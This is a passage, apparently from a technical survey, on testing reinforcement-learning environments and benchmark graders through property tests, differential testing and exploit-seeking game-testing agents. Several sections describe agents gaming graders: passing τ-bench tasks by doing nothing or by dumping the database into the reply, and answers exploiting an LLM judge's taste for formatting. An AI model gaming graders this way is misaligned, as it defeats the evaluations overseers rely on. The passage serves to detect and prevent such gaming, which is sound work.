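Libraries of environments and learning algorithms include functions that automatically check a few properties. Gymnasium defines the usual Python interface between an agent and its environment, and Stable-Baselines3 provides learning algorithms that use it. Both have a function named check_env. According to Stable-Baselines3's *Gym Environment Checker*, the library's version checks that an environment follows the interface and, optionally, that it works with the library's algorithms.

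These are mostly checks of form. An older version, in Stable-Baselines' *Source code for stable_baselines.common.env_checker*, requires the reward to be a number, the end-of-episode signal to be true or false, and the additional information to be a Python dictionary. For environments with an explicit goal, it also recomputes the reward and compares it with the value the environment returned. This catches inconsistencies between the two, but it misses errors in the reward formula because they affect both values in the same way.

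Gymnasium has an active checker, which makes its own calls to the environment, and a passive one, which checks the calls made during ordinary use. Both cover the permitted observations and actions as well as the reset, step and display functions. According to the Farama Foundation's *Source code for gymnasium.utils.env_checker*, some of the assertions come from PettingZoo, a library for multi-agent environments.

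The active checker also tests whether the same seed gives the same result. Code quoted in a bug report on GitHub shows that it checks this after a reset and after a single step. An environment could pass and still behave randomly later, for instance when a parcel reappears after delivery. The older Gym library's test, in a copy published by Qodo, is stricter because it runs two instances of an environment with the same random actions for many steps and compares every output. It skips environments that their developers have marked as nondeterministic.

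An environment can pass all of these checks and still be wrong for years. In June 2019, a user reported in GitHub's *Contact forces are zero in Ant-v2/v3* (2019) that 84 of the 111 numbers the robot observes were always zero. Those numbers should have described contact forces, including when the robot was standing on the ground. The user had found the error by running 100 episodes of random actions and printing the size of those numbers at each step, in effect a property test done by hand. Zero is a valid value, so a check of form would not reject it. Another user pointed out that the error changed the reward in Ant and Humanoid, depending on the installed version of MuJoCo.

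The contact penalty stayed at zero until version 5 of these environments. The Farama Foundation's notes on that version also list mistakes in the extra information returned with each step. The field for the effort penalty sometimes contained the contact penalty instead, or left out the weight that the reward formula applied. Testing two simple properties would have caught most of this. Every observed number should change at some point in long random play, and the listed parts of the reward should add up to the reward.

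Recorded results can also be wrong even when the environment works correctly. Gou and Lu built a tiny environment that gives a reward of 1 on the first step, 2 on the second and so on, and ends after the fifth, so every episode should total 15. They ran three episodes in each of two copies. Gymnasium 1.3, in one of its reset modes, recorded the first episode in each copy correctly but lost the first reward in the other four, recording them as four steps long with a total of 14. Version 1.4 fixed this.

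They also seeded faults in the data passing between environments and learning programs, such as values that arrived a step late or lost precision. A check that training produced a minimum improvement caught at most one faulty run in ten, unless every value was wrong. Recording the data at both ends and comparing the records caught the fault in all 585 faulty runs where they tried it. On Pendulum, this added about 3% to training time. The comparison can't detect an error inside the environment, because both records would contain the same wrong value.

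### Graders that pay for nothing

The do-nothing test is among the easiest ways to check a grader. Zhu and colleagues included the reasoning behind it in their Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which they based on 17 benchmarks, earlier reports of problems and their own experience. The checklist covers task validity, outcome validity and whether developers report their benchmark's weaknesses.

An agent that did nothing passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks but only 6% of its retail tasks, because fewer of the retail requests are impossible. When a task is deliberately impossible, a grader that checks only the database can't distinguish an agent that correctly refuses from one that does nothing, so it would also have to check for an explanation to the customer. In WebArena, where agents use copies of websites, some questions have no answer, and the language model judge accepted an empty reply as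 correct.

The opposite strategy is to submit everything. Some τ-bench graders search the reply for specific text, so an agent that copies the entire database into its reply passes 2% of the airline tasks and 3.6% of the retail tasks. A tester could add the property that a reply listing every possible answer must fail.

Several other items in the checklist are metamorphic properties, though it doesn't call them that. For example, a correct answer should still pass when it is rephrased, but fail when "not" is added. Wang and colleagues describe the checklist as manual inspection, and much of it requires judgement, but a program can run tests like these on every task. Their own checklist of 30 questions includes quick attacks to try before release.

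### Changing format and content separately

*Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Akter, Shihab and Sharma, 2026) measures how much of a score depends on features that shouldn't matter. Its evaluator stress test takes an answer that a language model has graded and makes five versions with a different format, such as bullet points instead of paragraphs. It makes five more that keep the format but paraphrase the text or extract its key information. Automatic checks reject versions whose meaning has changed too much.

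Let Δ*f* be the average fall in the score when the format changes, and Δ*c* the average fall when the content changes. The test computes

*G* = Δ*f* / (Δ*f* + Δ*c* + ε)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A result above 0.6 counts as a sign that the answer is exploiting the judge's taste in formatting.

The judge gave two example answers from the paper nearly the same score, 8.1 and 8.2 out of 10. People gave the first 7.9 and the second, a repetitive answer full of headings and bullet points, 5.1. For the good answer, Δ*f* was 0.08 and Δ*c* was 0.15, so *G* is about 0.35. For the repetitive answer, Δ*f* was 0.31 and Δ*c* was −0.12, so *G* is about 1.6. The test separates the two answers, but the paper is wrong that *G* always lies between 0 and 1, since it can fall outside that range when changing the content raises the score. The choice of paraphrases is also odd,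 because a good judge should hardly react to them.

For agents in simulated worlds, the equivalent of changing the format is to slightly change the physics, or to change the boundaries or observation noise. If a high reward disappears when gravity changes slightly, the agent may have been exploiting a bug in the simulator, or it may have learned a legitimate but fragile skill.

Akter and colleagues report results from 15 environments: five Atari games, four MuJoCo tasks, three grid worlds and three of their own. Experts labelled 2,156 episodes from agents trained with five learning algorithms. Of the flagged episodes, 78.4% involved an exploit (precision), and 81.7% of all exploits were flagged (recall).

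However, these figures don't measure how well the stress test works, because they come from a combination of six detectors, none of which changes the physics, according to the paper's appendix. Two of the detectors compare the reward with a separate measure of the true objective, which designers of a new environment usually lack.

On 1,200 written answers labelled by people, a combination of three detectors, including the stress test, reached a precision of 74.2% and a recall of 78.6%. On its own, the stress test caught 76% of the exploits that relied on format, but only 12 to 18% of those that didn't, such as confident falsehoods and invented citations. It would probably miss Flaw D too, because repeated deliveries still earn reward when the depot is moved or the grid is enlarged.

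### Language models as test authors

Language models can now do much of the work of writing properties. Maaz and colleagues had an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 read the code and documentation of 100 Python packages, write Hypothesis tests, run them, and report the failures it considered real bugs. The team reviewed 50 of the agent's 984 reports and judged 56% valid bugs and 32% both valid and worth reporting to the developers. Both rates may be lower across all 984, because the sample excluded the fifth of the reports that an automatic review had scored lowest. Of the 21 reports with the highest score on a later rubric, 18 were valid.

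One valid bug was in NumPy, Python's main numerical library. A function that draws random numbers from the Wald distribution should never return a negative number, but rounding errors sometimes caused it to. The developers accepted a fix. In another package, the agent tested whether Easter always falls on a Sunday and found dates that didn't. The developers replied that these dates came from a different calendar and were intended, but agreed that the behaviour was confusing. A property test can show that code violates a property, but someone who knows what the designers intended still has to decide whether the property was right.

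Jing and colleagues seeded 365 faults in 40 Python libraries to measure what such agents miss. The best model they tested found 83.4% of them. *Spec-Driven PBT* (Shukla, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) later reached 88% on the same faults with the newer Claude Opus 5. In the earlier study, the hardest faults to find were those that appear only over a sequence of calls, as most flaws in an environment do. Agents found 51% of these faults, averaged over eight models, compared with 66% of the simplest.

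The input generator caused many of the misses. In a sample of failed attempts, 31% had a filter that threw out exactly the inputs that would have triggered the bug, and another 31% used too narrow a range of values. A tester of the courier's world would make the same mistakes by starting every run in the interior and discarding any run that reached a corner as unrealistic. The parcel-count check would then never fail, even though it tests the right property.

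The instructions also affected how many faults the model found. When Jing and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8 to write a test that fails, it usually stopped after exposing one bug and found 39% of the faults. When they asked for property tests of the whole documented behaviour, it found 81%.

### Whether properties can catch the unforeseen

Someone has to think of a property before a program can test it, so this method may seem able to find only the mistakes that designers already had in mind. Flaw D appears to support this view. A test that the total score never exceeds five would expose it, but a designer who has never imagined delivering the same parcel twice will take that limit for granted. The designers most likely to write the test have already thought of redelivery and would probably have prevented it.

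A more general property works better. Maaz and colleagues gave their agent a list of useful patterns that includes pairs of operations that undo each other, such as adding and removing. Picking up a parcel and dropping it in the same place should be such a pair. If the courier starts with empty hands, doing both should leave the parcels and the score unchanged. The test fails in a corner, where a copy stays in the courier's hands, and at the depot, where the score goes up by one. This property catches flaws B and D without mentioning copies or repeated deliveries.

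Real software is a better test than invented flaws, for which it is easy to pick the right property. Shukla and colleagues studied 25 applications that AI agents had written from product descriptions. One agent wrote properties from the description before it looked at the code, and another worked from the code alone. In a photo-sharing application, the description stated that following a public account takes effect immediately. The first agent tested this for six possible histories between two users, including one in which an earlier request was still pending from when the account was private. In that case, a new attempt to follow the account stayed pending forever. The property could catch this without mentioning leftover requests, which the description also omitted, but the generator had to produce a history that contained one.

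The two agents found 169 apparent bugs, including 56 that only the first found and 43 that only the second found. A language model judged which failures were real, and people confirmed its judgement in a sample of 25. Bugs found only from the descriptions more often broke the application's rules, such as by allowing an action that should have been impossible. Those found only from the code more often involved badly formed input. For example, one application checked a new username exactly as the user typed it but stored it in a slightly different form, so some users couldn't log in. No product description would mention this, and the agent discovered it by noticing that two parts of the code were inconsistent.

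Designers of AI environments could use both sources, since they have task descriptions as well as code. The description matters most when two pieces of code conflict. In a chat application, the code that decides whether to show the button for removing a member and the code that carries out the removal had different rules for members of equal rank. Both agents found the conflict, but the one that had seen only the code proposed changing the part that was correct.

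## Differential testing across implementations

Differential testing gives two implementations of an environment the same seed and the same actions and compares what they return after each step. The second implementation supplies an expected result for every output, so testers don't have to write properties first. Designers often have a second implementation already because they rewrite slow environments to run on faster hardware.

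The method became established in compiler testing. *Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) describes feeding randomly generated programs to several C compilers at the computer company DIGITAL. A compiler whose result differed from the others' might have a bug. The engineers didn't have to work out what each program should print, so they could run huge numbers of tests and examine only the few that produced differences.

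A difference between two implementations isn't always a bug. The C language leaves some behaviour up to the compiler, so two compilers can disagree and both be right. McKeeman discarded tests that depended on such behaviour, and printed only a few digits of decimal numbers so that rounding differences wouldn't count. A difference also doesn't show which program is wrong, so someone still has to investigate. Graders for programming tasks often compare a submission with a reference solution in the same way, but differential testing of an environment compares two versions of the environment itself.

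### Exact and approximate equivalence

Two environments are exactly equivalent if, for every seed and every sequence of actions, they return the same observations, rewards and end-of-episode signals at every step. Karten, Appapogu and Jin (2026), in *Automatic Generation of High-Performance RL Environments*, use this definition for games. For physics simulations they use a weaker one, ε-equivalence, which allows small numerical differences. If *x* and *x*′ are the outputs of the two versions, every component *i* at every step *t* must satisfy

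|*x*ₜ,ᵢ − *x*′ₜ,ᵢ| ≤ ε

With ε = 0.001, joint angles of 0.5000 and 0.5008 count as equal, but 0.5000 and 0.5020 don't.

The courier's world has no decimals, so the designers can require the original and fast versions to match exactly. The run that exploits flaw D earns 91 points in the original but only 90 in the fast version. Comparing the two reveals the missing point on step 200, which is flaw C. The comparison does not detect the 89 undeserved points before that, because both versions use the same delivery rule.

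Both versions must start from the same state. In *Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants* (2026), three statistical tests compared separately recorded logs of Acrobot, a task with a two-part pendulum. All three raised an alarm when only the seed had changed, because a new seed leads to different states and the tests couldn't distinguish those from a change in physics. Sharing a seed may not be enough, because two implementations with different random number generators turn the same seed into different starting states. A tester may therefore have to copy the random draws from one implementation to the other.

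### Why small differences grow

Computers round decimal numbers, so the order of addition can change the result. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Two correct physics engines that add forces in different orders will therefore disagree slightly. Gou and Lu found that even two builds of MuJoCo on different machines differed by 8.9 × 10⁻¹⁶ after the first step.

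In many physical systems, such a difference grows by a roughly constant factor per step. If it starts at *d*₀, then after *t* steps it is about

*d*ₜ ≈ *d*₀ e^(λ*t*)

where λ is the largest Lyapunov exponent, a measure of how fast nearby states separate. A positive λ means that they move apart, and a negative λ means that they converge. Suppose the difference doubles every ten steps. It takes about 40 doublings, or 400 steps, for 8.9 × 10⁻¹⁶ to exceed a tolerance of 0.001. Two versions without any bug would then fail the comparison well before the end of a 1,000-step episode.

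Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured this exponent for simulated robots. When they tilted a walking robot's torso by an extra 0.0005 degrees at the start, its run diverged significantly from the original after about 50 steps. The exponent was positive for trained agents in all the walking and running tasks, but it was zero when the agent took no actions. An agent that observes a slightly different state chooses a slightly different action, which adds to the difference.

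Replaying a fixed list of actions in both versions stops the agent from reacting to small differences, but collisions can still magnify them. A tester could raise the tolerance ε, at the risk of hiding real bugs. It is often better to copy the state from one version to the other before each step and compare only that step's result, so that errors can't accumulate.

That requires a complete copy of the state. According to MuJoCo's *Simulation* documentation page, positions and velocities aren't enough for exact reproduction, because the engine also uses the previous step's accelerations as a first guess. Leaving them out has a negligible effect on one step, but the runs can soon diverge.

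It also helps to compare each implementation with itself first. Isaac Lab's *Reproducibility and Determinism* states that the simulator gives identical results for rigid bodies on the same hardware and software version. Results can vary between hardware configurations, and the underlying engine, PhysX, does not guarantee identical results for cloth or soft bodies.

### Five environments translated by coding agents

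Running the environment can take 50 to 90% of the time needed to train an agent. Karten and colleagues had a coding agent based on Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview write faster versions of five environments:

- Pong, from C into Rust and JAX, a Google library for fast numerical code
- HalfCheetah, in which a two-legged robot learns to run, from MuJoCo into JAX
- a Game Boy emulator, from C and Python into Rust
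- Pokémon Showdown, a battle simulator with over 100,000 lines of code, from TypeScript into JAX
- a Pokémon card game, from rules on the web into Python and then JAX

People wrote the prompts and designed the test structure, and the agent wrote all the environment code. The cost ranged from $0.05 for Pong to an estimated $6 for the battle simulator, which trained agents about 22,000 times faster than the original.

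The tests had four levels, and a failure at any level sent the agent back to repair the code:

1. The agent translates one component and tests it alone. For HalfCheetah, one such test checks that the mass matrix, which relates the robot's accelerations to forces, is symmetric.
2. Further tests check that components work together.
3. Both versions run 100 full episodes with matched seeds and identical actions, and the test compares every step. HalfCheetah had a tolerance of 0.001, and the other four had to match exactly.
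4. Policies trained in one version run in the other, to check that they earn about the same reward.

The component tests matter because a mismatch between whole episodes doesn't reveal its cause. In one HalfCheetah translation, the Coriolis force, which arises when connected parts rotate, had the wrong sign. An agent that had only whole-episode tests couldn't isolate errors like this. It kept rewriting other code and still had no correct translation after 42 iterations. With tests at every level, the translation converged in 5 iterations.

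The figure of 5 iterations may overstate the method's advantage. Elsewhere, Karten and colleagues report that HalfCheetah took 20 iterations and cost $3.26, including four revisions of the contact-handling code. The successful run in the comparison cost $0.82, almost exactly a quarter of that, so it may cover only one of those revisions. Even 20 iterations would be a clear improvement on 42 without success. On Pong, which has much simpler rules, whole-episode tests alone succeeded in 15 iterations, compared with 13 for the full set of tests.

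In the battle simulator, component tests caught 68% of the bugs, interaction tests 24% and whole-episode comparisons 8%. The whole-episode comparisons came last, so they could catch only bugs the earlier tests had missed.

All five translations passed the 100 episodes, but exact equivalence requires a match on every seed and action sequence, which is far more than 100 episodes can test. For example, the translated battle simulator leaves out some modules for rare rules. An episode that depended on one of those rules would presumably differ from the original, so evidently none of the 100 episodes depended on them.

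### Checking the transfer results

The fourth level tests the two versions in states that trained agents reach. Each pair in the table gives the average score in the new version and then the score in the original. For the two Pokémon games against scripted opponents, the table gives the share of games won instead.

| Environment | Policies trained in the original | Policies trained in the new version | Allowed difference |
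|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 28.01 / 28.04 | 28.23 / 28.22 | 1.0 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,398 / 1,389 | 1,026 / 1,133 | 100 |
| Game Boy emulator | 12.01 / 11.99 | 12.06 / 12.06 | 0.5 |
| Pokémon battles | 0.313 / 0.313 | 0.406 / 0.406 | 0.02 |
| Pokémon card game | 0.575 / 0.543 | 0.583 / 0.558 | 0.05 |

Karten and colleagues mark every row as equivalent, using a procedure called two one-sided tests. It starts by assuming that the versions differ by at least the allowed amount, and confirms equivalence only if the data make that unlikely. The average scores of the HalfCheetah policies trained in the new version differ by 107, more than the allowed 100, so the procedure can't confirm equivalence from these averages. Either one of the published figures is wrong or the test used different data.

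The scores of the HalfCheetah policies trained in the original differ by only 9 between the two versions. But the standard deviation across the ten policies was about 500, so even this result supports equivalence only if the test compared each policy's score in one version with its score in the other.

In the battle simulator, each policy won equally often in both versions, but policies trained in the new version won 41% of their battles and those trained in the original won 31%. Karten and colleagues define the gap they look for as a difference in policy quality caused by training in one version rather than the other, so this result counts as one. But the original may have been too slow for its policies to get enough practice, in which case the difference wouldn't reflect different rules.

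They also warn that a stronger policy may reach states that weak policies and random play never visit, and the versions might differ there. This is a serious limitation for the battle simulator, whose policies lost most of their games. They recommend repeating the transfer test as policies improve.

### Faults that barely affect the score

A policy can also score normally after training on faulty data. Gou and Lu inserted their faults in four control tasks: Pendulum, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Pusher (in which a robot arm pushes an object to a goal). They delayed or rounded the data passing between the environment and the learning program, replaced values with zeros or with values from another copy of the environment, added false episode endings, and skipped steps. Each fault changed a single value, a fraction of the values or all of them, and the team ran every case with three random seeds.

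The usual checks for successful training missed most of these faults. Even when every value was wrong, requiring a minimum improvement in the learning curve caught only 33 to 48% of the runs, depending on the task. Comparing the final score with those of ten fault-free runs caught at most 21% unless every value was wrong. The team then tested the final policies in clean environments. Of the 728 faulty runs that had passed both checks, 723 had policies that scored no more than three standard deviations below the fault-free ones.

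Ordinary randomness hid the faults. On HalfCheetah, changing one value moved the final score by a median of 85 points, while scores from different seeds had a standard deviation of 146. Still, in 888 of 900 runs, the trained network ended with weights different from those of the fault-free run with the same seed, and faults in the reward also made the logged scores wrong.

These results weaken the case for using policy transfer to test equivalence. Training on faulty data and testing in a clean environment is much like training in a faulty translation and testing in the original. If a translation occasionally returned a wrong reward, policies trained in it could probably still pass the transfer test.

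Gou and Lu compare records from both ends step by step, a method they call a step ledger. It caught every fault. A fault between the two ends is by definition a difference between the records, so the comparison has to reveal it. The ledger also identified the first altered step and field, and it raised no false alarms in 81 runs without such a fault. Gou and Lu used it on Pendulum, Hopper and Pusher, but not on HalfCheetah.

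Both records describe the same run, so chaos doesn't affect this comparison. The ledger worked even when the environment ran on a laptop and the learning program ran on a workstation. In that setup, rounding differences made the final weights differ from those of a run on one machine.

The ledger doesn't cover the learning program's own log of results, where Gymnasium 1.3 lost the first reward of most episodes. Catching that error requires separately recording each episode's length and total reward at the environment. Other libraries have had faults in the data itself. Tianshou dropped rewards that an agent earned during its opponent's move, and PettingZoo converted some continuous actions to whole numbers.

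The experiments used one learning algorithm and tasks that give frequent rewards. Where rewards are rare, losing one might harm the policy more and be easier to notice in its score.

The choice of implementation for the learning algorithm can matter more than any of these faults. Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, compared five implementations of the algorithm PPO on 56 games. Three reached superhuman scores in half of their trials, and the other two in less than 15%. The researchers also repeated a published study with a different implementation of another algorithm, and two of the three outcomes they tested reversed. Anyone who compares two versions of an environment by training agents in them should therefore use the same implementation for both.

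### When both versions share a mistake

The main objection to differential testing is that two implementations can be wrong in the same way. In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested how often this happens (*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*). Students at two universities independently wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests to enter the experiment. The researchers then ran every version on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted version.

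The programs were very reliable, and six never failed. But on 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed together. If failures were independent, the programs' individual failure rates would have led to only about 126 such inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Some of the shared mistakes were in geometry. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case.

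Knight and Leveson warned against running two versions on many inputs and assuming that the output was correct whenever the versions agreed, as some engineers had proposed. But their count of joint failures overstates the problem for differential testing, because two programs can fail on the same input with different wrong answers. The same mistake can also make one program fail on inputs that the other handles correctly. Forgetting the 180-degree case made one program fail on 231 inputs and another on only 37 of those same inputs. Comparing the two programs would have exposed the mistake on the other 194.

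Code written by language models has the same weakness. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs from five agent systems, written in Python, Rust and Pascal. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected by chance. Many programs made the same mistake when finding the smallest circle that contains three points. They used the circle through all three, which is too large if the points form an obtuse triangle.

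Changing the programming language often didn't help. Among 146 pairs of faulty programs in different languages, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. Comparing two such programs could miss the mistake, however many inputs the tester tried. But 27 of the 48 programs never failed, so a randomly chosen partner would have had a 57% chance of exposing a faulty program's mistakes.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues found similar results in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), which tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. On average, 65.9% of pairs of solutions failed the same ordinary tests significantly more often than they would by chance. For edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, the figure was 71.8%. The higher figure is a problem for environments, because their flaws often occur at edges such as the last step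 of an episode or the corner of a grid.

Using different models helped somewhat. A vote among five solutions from a mixture of models achieved 44% of the improvement in reliability that independent failures would have allowed, compared with 24% for five solutions from one model. Changing the prompt made almost no difference. A designer who wants a second implementation for testing is therefore better off using a different model than asking the same one to be more creative.

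Physics engines can share errors too. *GAUGE* (2026) compared three engines, Isaac Sim, Newton and Genesis, with measurements of real objects. One test used Newton's cradle, a row of hanging balls in which a swinging ball at one end sends out the ball at the other. Isaac Sim and Newton reached only 20% and 26% of the real cradle's efficiency in transferring momentum, so they would have looked similar if compared only with each other. In a cloth-flinging test, Isaac Sim's error was about 15 times Genesis's, so comparing those two would have revealed a problem.

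In translations like those of Karten and colleagues, the coding agent reads the original code by design, so a perfect translation reproduces the original's flaws. Finding flaw D by comparison would require a version of the courier's world written from the task description alone. If the description specifies that delivered parcels leave the grid, the new version wouldn't let the courier pick one up again, and the comparison would expose the flaw at the first redelivery. If it specifies only that each delivery earns a point, the new version may well have the same flaw.

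## Game-testing agents rewarded for coverage or for exploits

A learning agent can find flaw D, the repeated delivery, because delivering the same parcel again earns more reward. It doesn't need a second version of the courier's world for comparison. A tester can steer the agent's search by choosing what to reward. Much of the research on this comes from video games, where human testers already look for gaps in walls, places where a character gets stuck, and tactics that win too easily.

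### What to pay a tester for

A tester can pay an agent for novelty, meaning for reaching situations that earlier runs have rarely reached. Gordillo, Bergdahl and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Playtesting Coverage via Curiosity Driven Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used a simple version of this at the games company Electronic Arts (EA). Their program keeps a list of places that any agent has visited. A position more than five metres from every place on the list becomes a new entry, and any other position counts as a visit to the nearest one. The reward for being at place *i* is

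*R*ᵢ = 0.5 × (1 − *N*ᵢ / 500)

where *N*ᵢ is the number of visits so far. The first visit earns almost 0.5, the 250th earns 0.25, and the 500th earns nothing.

In the courier's world, the "places" could be combinations of the courier's position and load. An agent rewarded for novelty would soon visit the corners, where flaw B copies parcels, and would try to carry more parcels, which leads to the crash in flaw A. It might also pick up a delivered parcel and drop it again for an undeserved point. But it would have no reason to repeat this, because it would only move between two familiar combinations, being at the depot with the parcel and without it. Testers would notice the undeserved point only if an oracle checked the payments for each parcel. If the combinations also included the running score, each undeserved point would create a new one, and the agent would have a reason to repeat the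 action.

An agent can instead be rewarded with the environment's own score. If it delivers a parcel twice by chance, the extra point makes it more likely to do so again. Training will probably produce a courier that takes one parcel to the depot and stays there, delivering it repeatedly until time runs out. A score near 90 makes flaw D hard to miss, but this agent is unlikely to exploit flaw B, because carrying copies from a corner to the depot takes longer than delivering the same parcel again.

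The tester can avoid this by rewarding agents for score except when they use a method that an earlier agent found. If picking up parcels at the depot no longer earns a reward, copying parcels becomes the most rewarding method left, and the next agent has a reason to find it. The search still misses flaws that don't raise the score, such as the crash. It also needs a rule for deciding when two methods are the same, and that rule can be wrong.

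### From FIFA 99 to first-person shooters

Researchers were searching games for high-scoring behaviour well before deep learning. *Evolutionary behavior testing of commercial computer games* (Chan, Denzinger and colleagues, 2004) used a genetic algorithm to look for ways to score straight from the kick-off in EA's football game FIFA 99. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidates, combines and alters the best ones, and discards the worst. Here, each candidate was a list of commands such as pass, shoot and move left.

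The program played each list ten times and gave the best ratings to lists that led to quick goals. If the team didn't score, the list's rating depended on how well the team kept the ball and how close it came to the goal. Many of the changes targeted the command at which the team lost the ball, and early trials without this targeting had little success.

About 100 lists scored in at least 80 of 100 further runs. The team spaced these runs out because FIFA 99's random number generator became less random when the program called it many times in quick succession. In one list, a winger kicks the ball towards the goal line. A defender slows down, apparently expecting it to go out, and the winger catches up and passes to a free player, who scores. This would be realistic once in a match, but it worked repeatedly.

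In a follow-up, *Dealing with parameterized actions in behavior testing of commercial computer games*, Denzinger, Loose and colleagues searched for ways to exploit corner kicks. Some very short sequences always scored, and others provoked the defenders into giving away penalties.

*Wuji* (Zheng, Xie and colleagues, 2019) combined genetic methods with deep reinforcement learning and rewarded agents for both winning and exploring. An agent may have to win to reach the later parts of a game, but if it only tries to win, it may never leave the usual route. The team studied 1,349 real bugs from four commercial games and used them to write four oracles. Wuji then found three previously unknown bugs in commercial games, which the developers confirmed.

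EA's work on exploits followed in 2020. In *Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bergdahl, Gordillo and colleagues rewarded agents for moving towards a goal and penalized them for moving away. In one small test map, the team had left a wall without a collision mesh, the invisible shape that stops characters from passing through. A scripted bot that followed the map's intended routes walked around the wall, but the agent learned to walk through it.

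After 5 million training steps, the agents were spread evenly across the map, but by the end of training they kept to a nearly optimal path. A tester who wants coverage from a score-seeking agent should therefore keep the records from early training, when the agent is still bad at the task. On another map, Bergdahl and colleagues planted five areas where a character would get stuck, and the places where agents ran out of time revealed all five.

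EA later used learning agents in production for difficult navigation in *Battlefield 2042* and *Dead Space*, and kept scripted bots for other behaviour, according to *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026).

### Reaching more of the map

Gordillo and colleagues tested their novelty reward on a map of 500 by 500 metres, with climbable walls, lifts and series of jumps. They used 320 agents to train one shared model, and often restarted episodes from places with few visits. After about 24 hours, the agents had covered 90% of the places estimated to be reachable. Random agents with the same restarts reached only the easy areas.

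The novelty reward only generated the runs, so the team needed separate oracles to detect bugs. Designers could draw a boundary around the playable area, and the program saved the route whenever an agent crossed it at a new point. One route went through a section of wall from which the team had deliberately removed the collision shape. On another, agents got stuck in a gap between two objects until the physics engine threw them into the sky, a flaw nobody had planted. The agents also found a corner where the slope of the walls let them climb to a platform without taking the lift.

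These rewards depend on the agent's exact position, which a tester can't always get from a finished game. *Inspector* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2022) measures novelty from screenshots instead. It trains one neural network to predict the output of a second, fixed network. The predictions are less accurate for unfamiliar images, so the prediction error can serve as the reward. In two sample games, Inspector's agents covered more of the map than a human tester. They also reached a corner where the character could stand on thin air, and a rock it could walk inside. Inspector could not automatically identify either as a bug.

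Bugs can also disrupt the training of the agents meant to find them. *Bayesian Optimization-based Search for Agent Control in Automated Game Testing* (Celemin, 2025) reports from preliminary tests at Tencent that a brief error in a game's state can damage the whole learning process. Celemin therefore uses an agent that has already learned to navigate in a controlled setting. A separate program chooses its next destination, favouring places with few visits nearby. On the way, the agent takes some random actions, with more in unfamiliar areas.

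In one-hour tests, this system covered 2.52 times as much of the map as an agent that went to randomly chosen destinations without random actions. When Celemin removed the random actions, the system still covered 2.43 times as much, so most of the gain came from choosing better destinations. But the random actions helped the agent find a planted "ghost wall", which looked solid but let characters through. Because a good navigator avoids walls, the agent went through this one many more times when it sometimes acted at random. Two searches with almost the same coverage can therefore differ greatly in how often they trigger a particular flaw.

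A single agent may also fail to see the effects of its own actions. In the maze game Lab Recruits, pressing a button can open a door in another room. In *Curiosity Driven Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for 3D Game Testing* (2025), Ferdous, Kifetew and colleagues added a second agent that only observes and reports what it sees to the first. The active agent received a higher reward when its observation differed from those in its memory. On most levels, the pair covered more doors and buttons than one agent, usually in less time, but on the large levels coverage peaked at about 55%. Ferdous and colleagues left bug recognition to future work.

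Even complete coverage of a game's states can leave some of its code untested, because different actions in the same state can call different functions. *CA2* (Adaikkappan, Martineau and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a target function to reach and shows it which functions its last action called. The agent learns from recordings of human testers. In the survival game Crafter, the team excluded functions that ran at every step, which left 94 possible targets. Agents with the call information reached their targets more reliably than agents without it. As in fuzzing, though, reaching a function doesn't guarantee finding any flaw in it.

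### Language models as playtesters

A language-model agent can start testing from instructions, without learning a new reward for each game. *Leveraging LLM Agents for Automated Video Game Testing* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes TITAN, which tests online role-playing games. TITAN condenses the game's state into short descriptions such as "low health" and suggests about five suitable actions. When progress stalls, the model reviews screenshots and its earlier actions, then tries a different approach.

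TITAN achieved a 95% completion rate on 20 tasks in two commercial games and found 15 bugs, four of them previously unknown. The best figures for other automated methods were 82% and nine bugs. Eight game-testing operations have adopted TITAN.

The suggested actions probably help TITAN finish tasks, but they could also steer it away from exploits. Its designers give drinking a healing potion at full health as an example of an action that makes little sense. Flaw D begins with an action that makes just as little sense, picking up a parcel that the courier has already delivered. The model can choose other actions, but its instructions favour the suggested ones. A tester looking for exploits might do better to reserve some attempts for actions with no obvious purpose.

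Other tools avoid long playthroughs by placing the game in the state they want to test. GameGen-Verifier does this for AI-generated web games, using program checks and a vision-language model to decide whether a rule works. Luo and colleagues report that its verdicts matched experts' labels 92.2% of the time across 100 games, compared with 58.8% for an alternative method. As with fuzzed starting states, a failure found this way may not matter if no player can reach that state.

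### Finding many exploits in NHL 26

Score-seeking agents are inefficient testers because they tend to settle on one method, so developers have to fix each exploit before the next search can find another. Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, measured this problem at EA and developed a method, RAID, to avoid it. They tested the computer-controlled goalkeeper in a development version of the ice hockey game NHL 26. Human testers normally look for the goalkeeper's weaknesses, and may have to repeat the work when the game changes.

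In each episode, an agent controls one forward against the goalkeeper. It uses the same controls as a human player and can act only once every five frames, with smoothed stick movements, so that a person could repeat what it finds. It earns reward for every goal, for moving the puck closer to the goal, and for taking shots that the game rates as likely to score.

The team first trained 20 agents separately with this reward, changing only the random seed. Each run took 16 to 152 minutes. Nine agents settled on a snapshot (a quick forehand shot) from the left side of the goal, and the other 11 settled on a backhand shot from the right. The 20 runs had found only these two scoring patterns, so agreement between runs is weak evidence that a search is complete.

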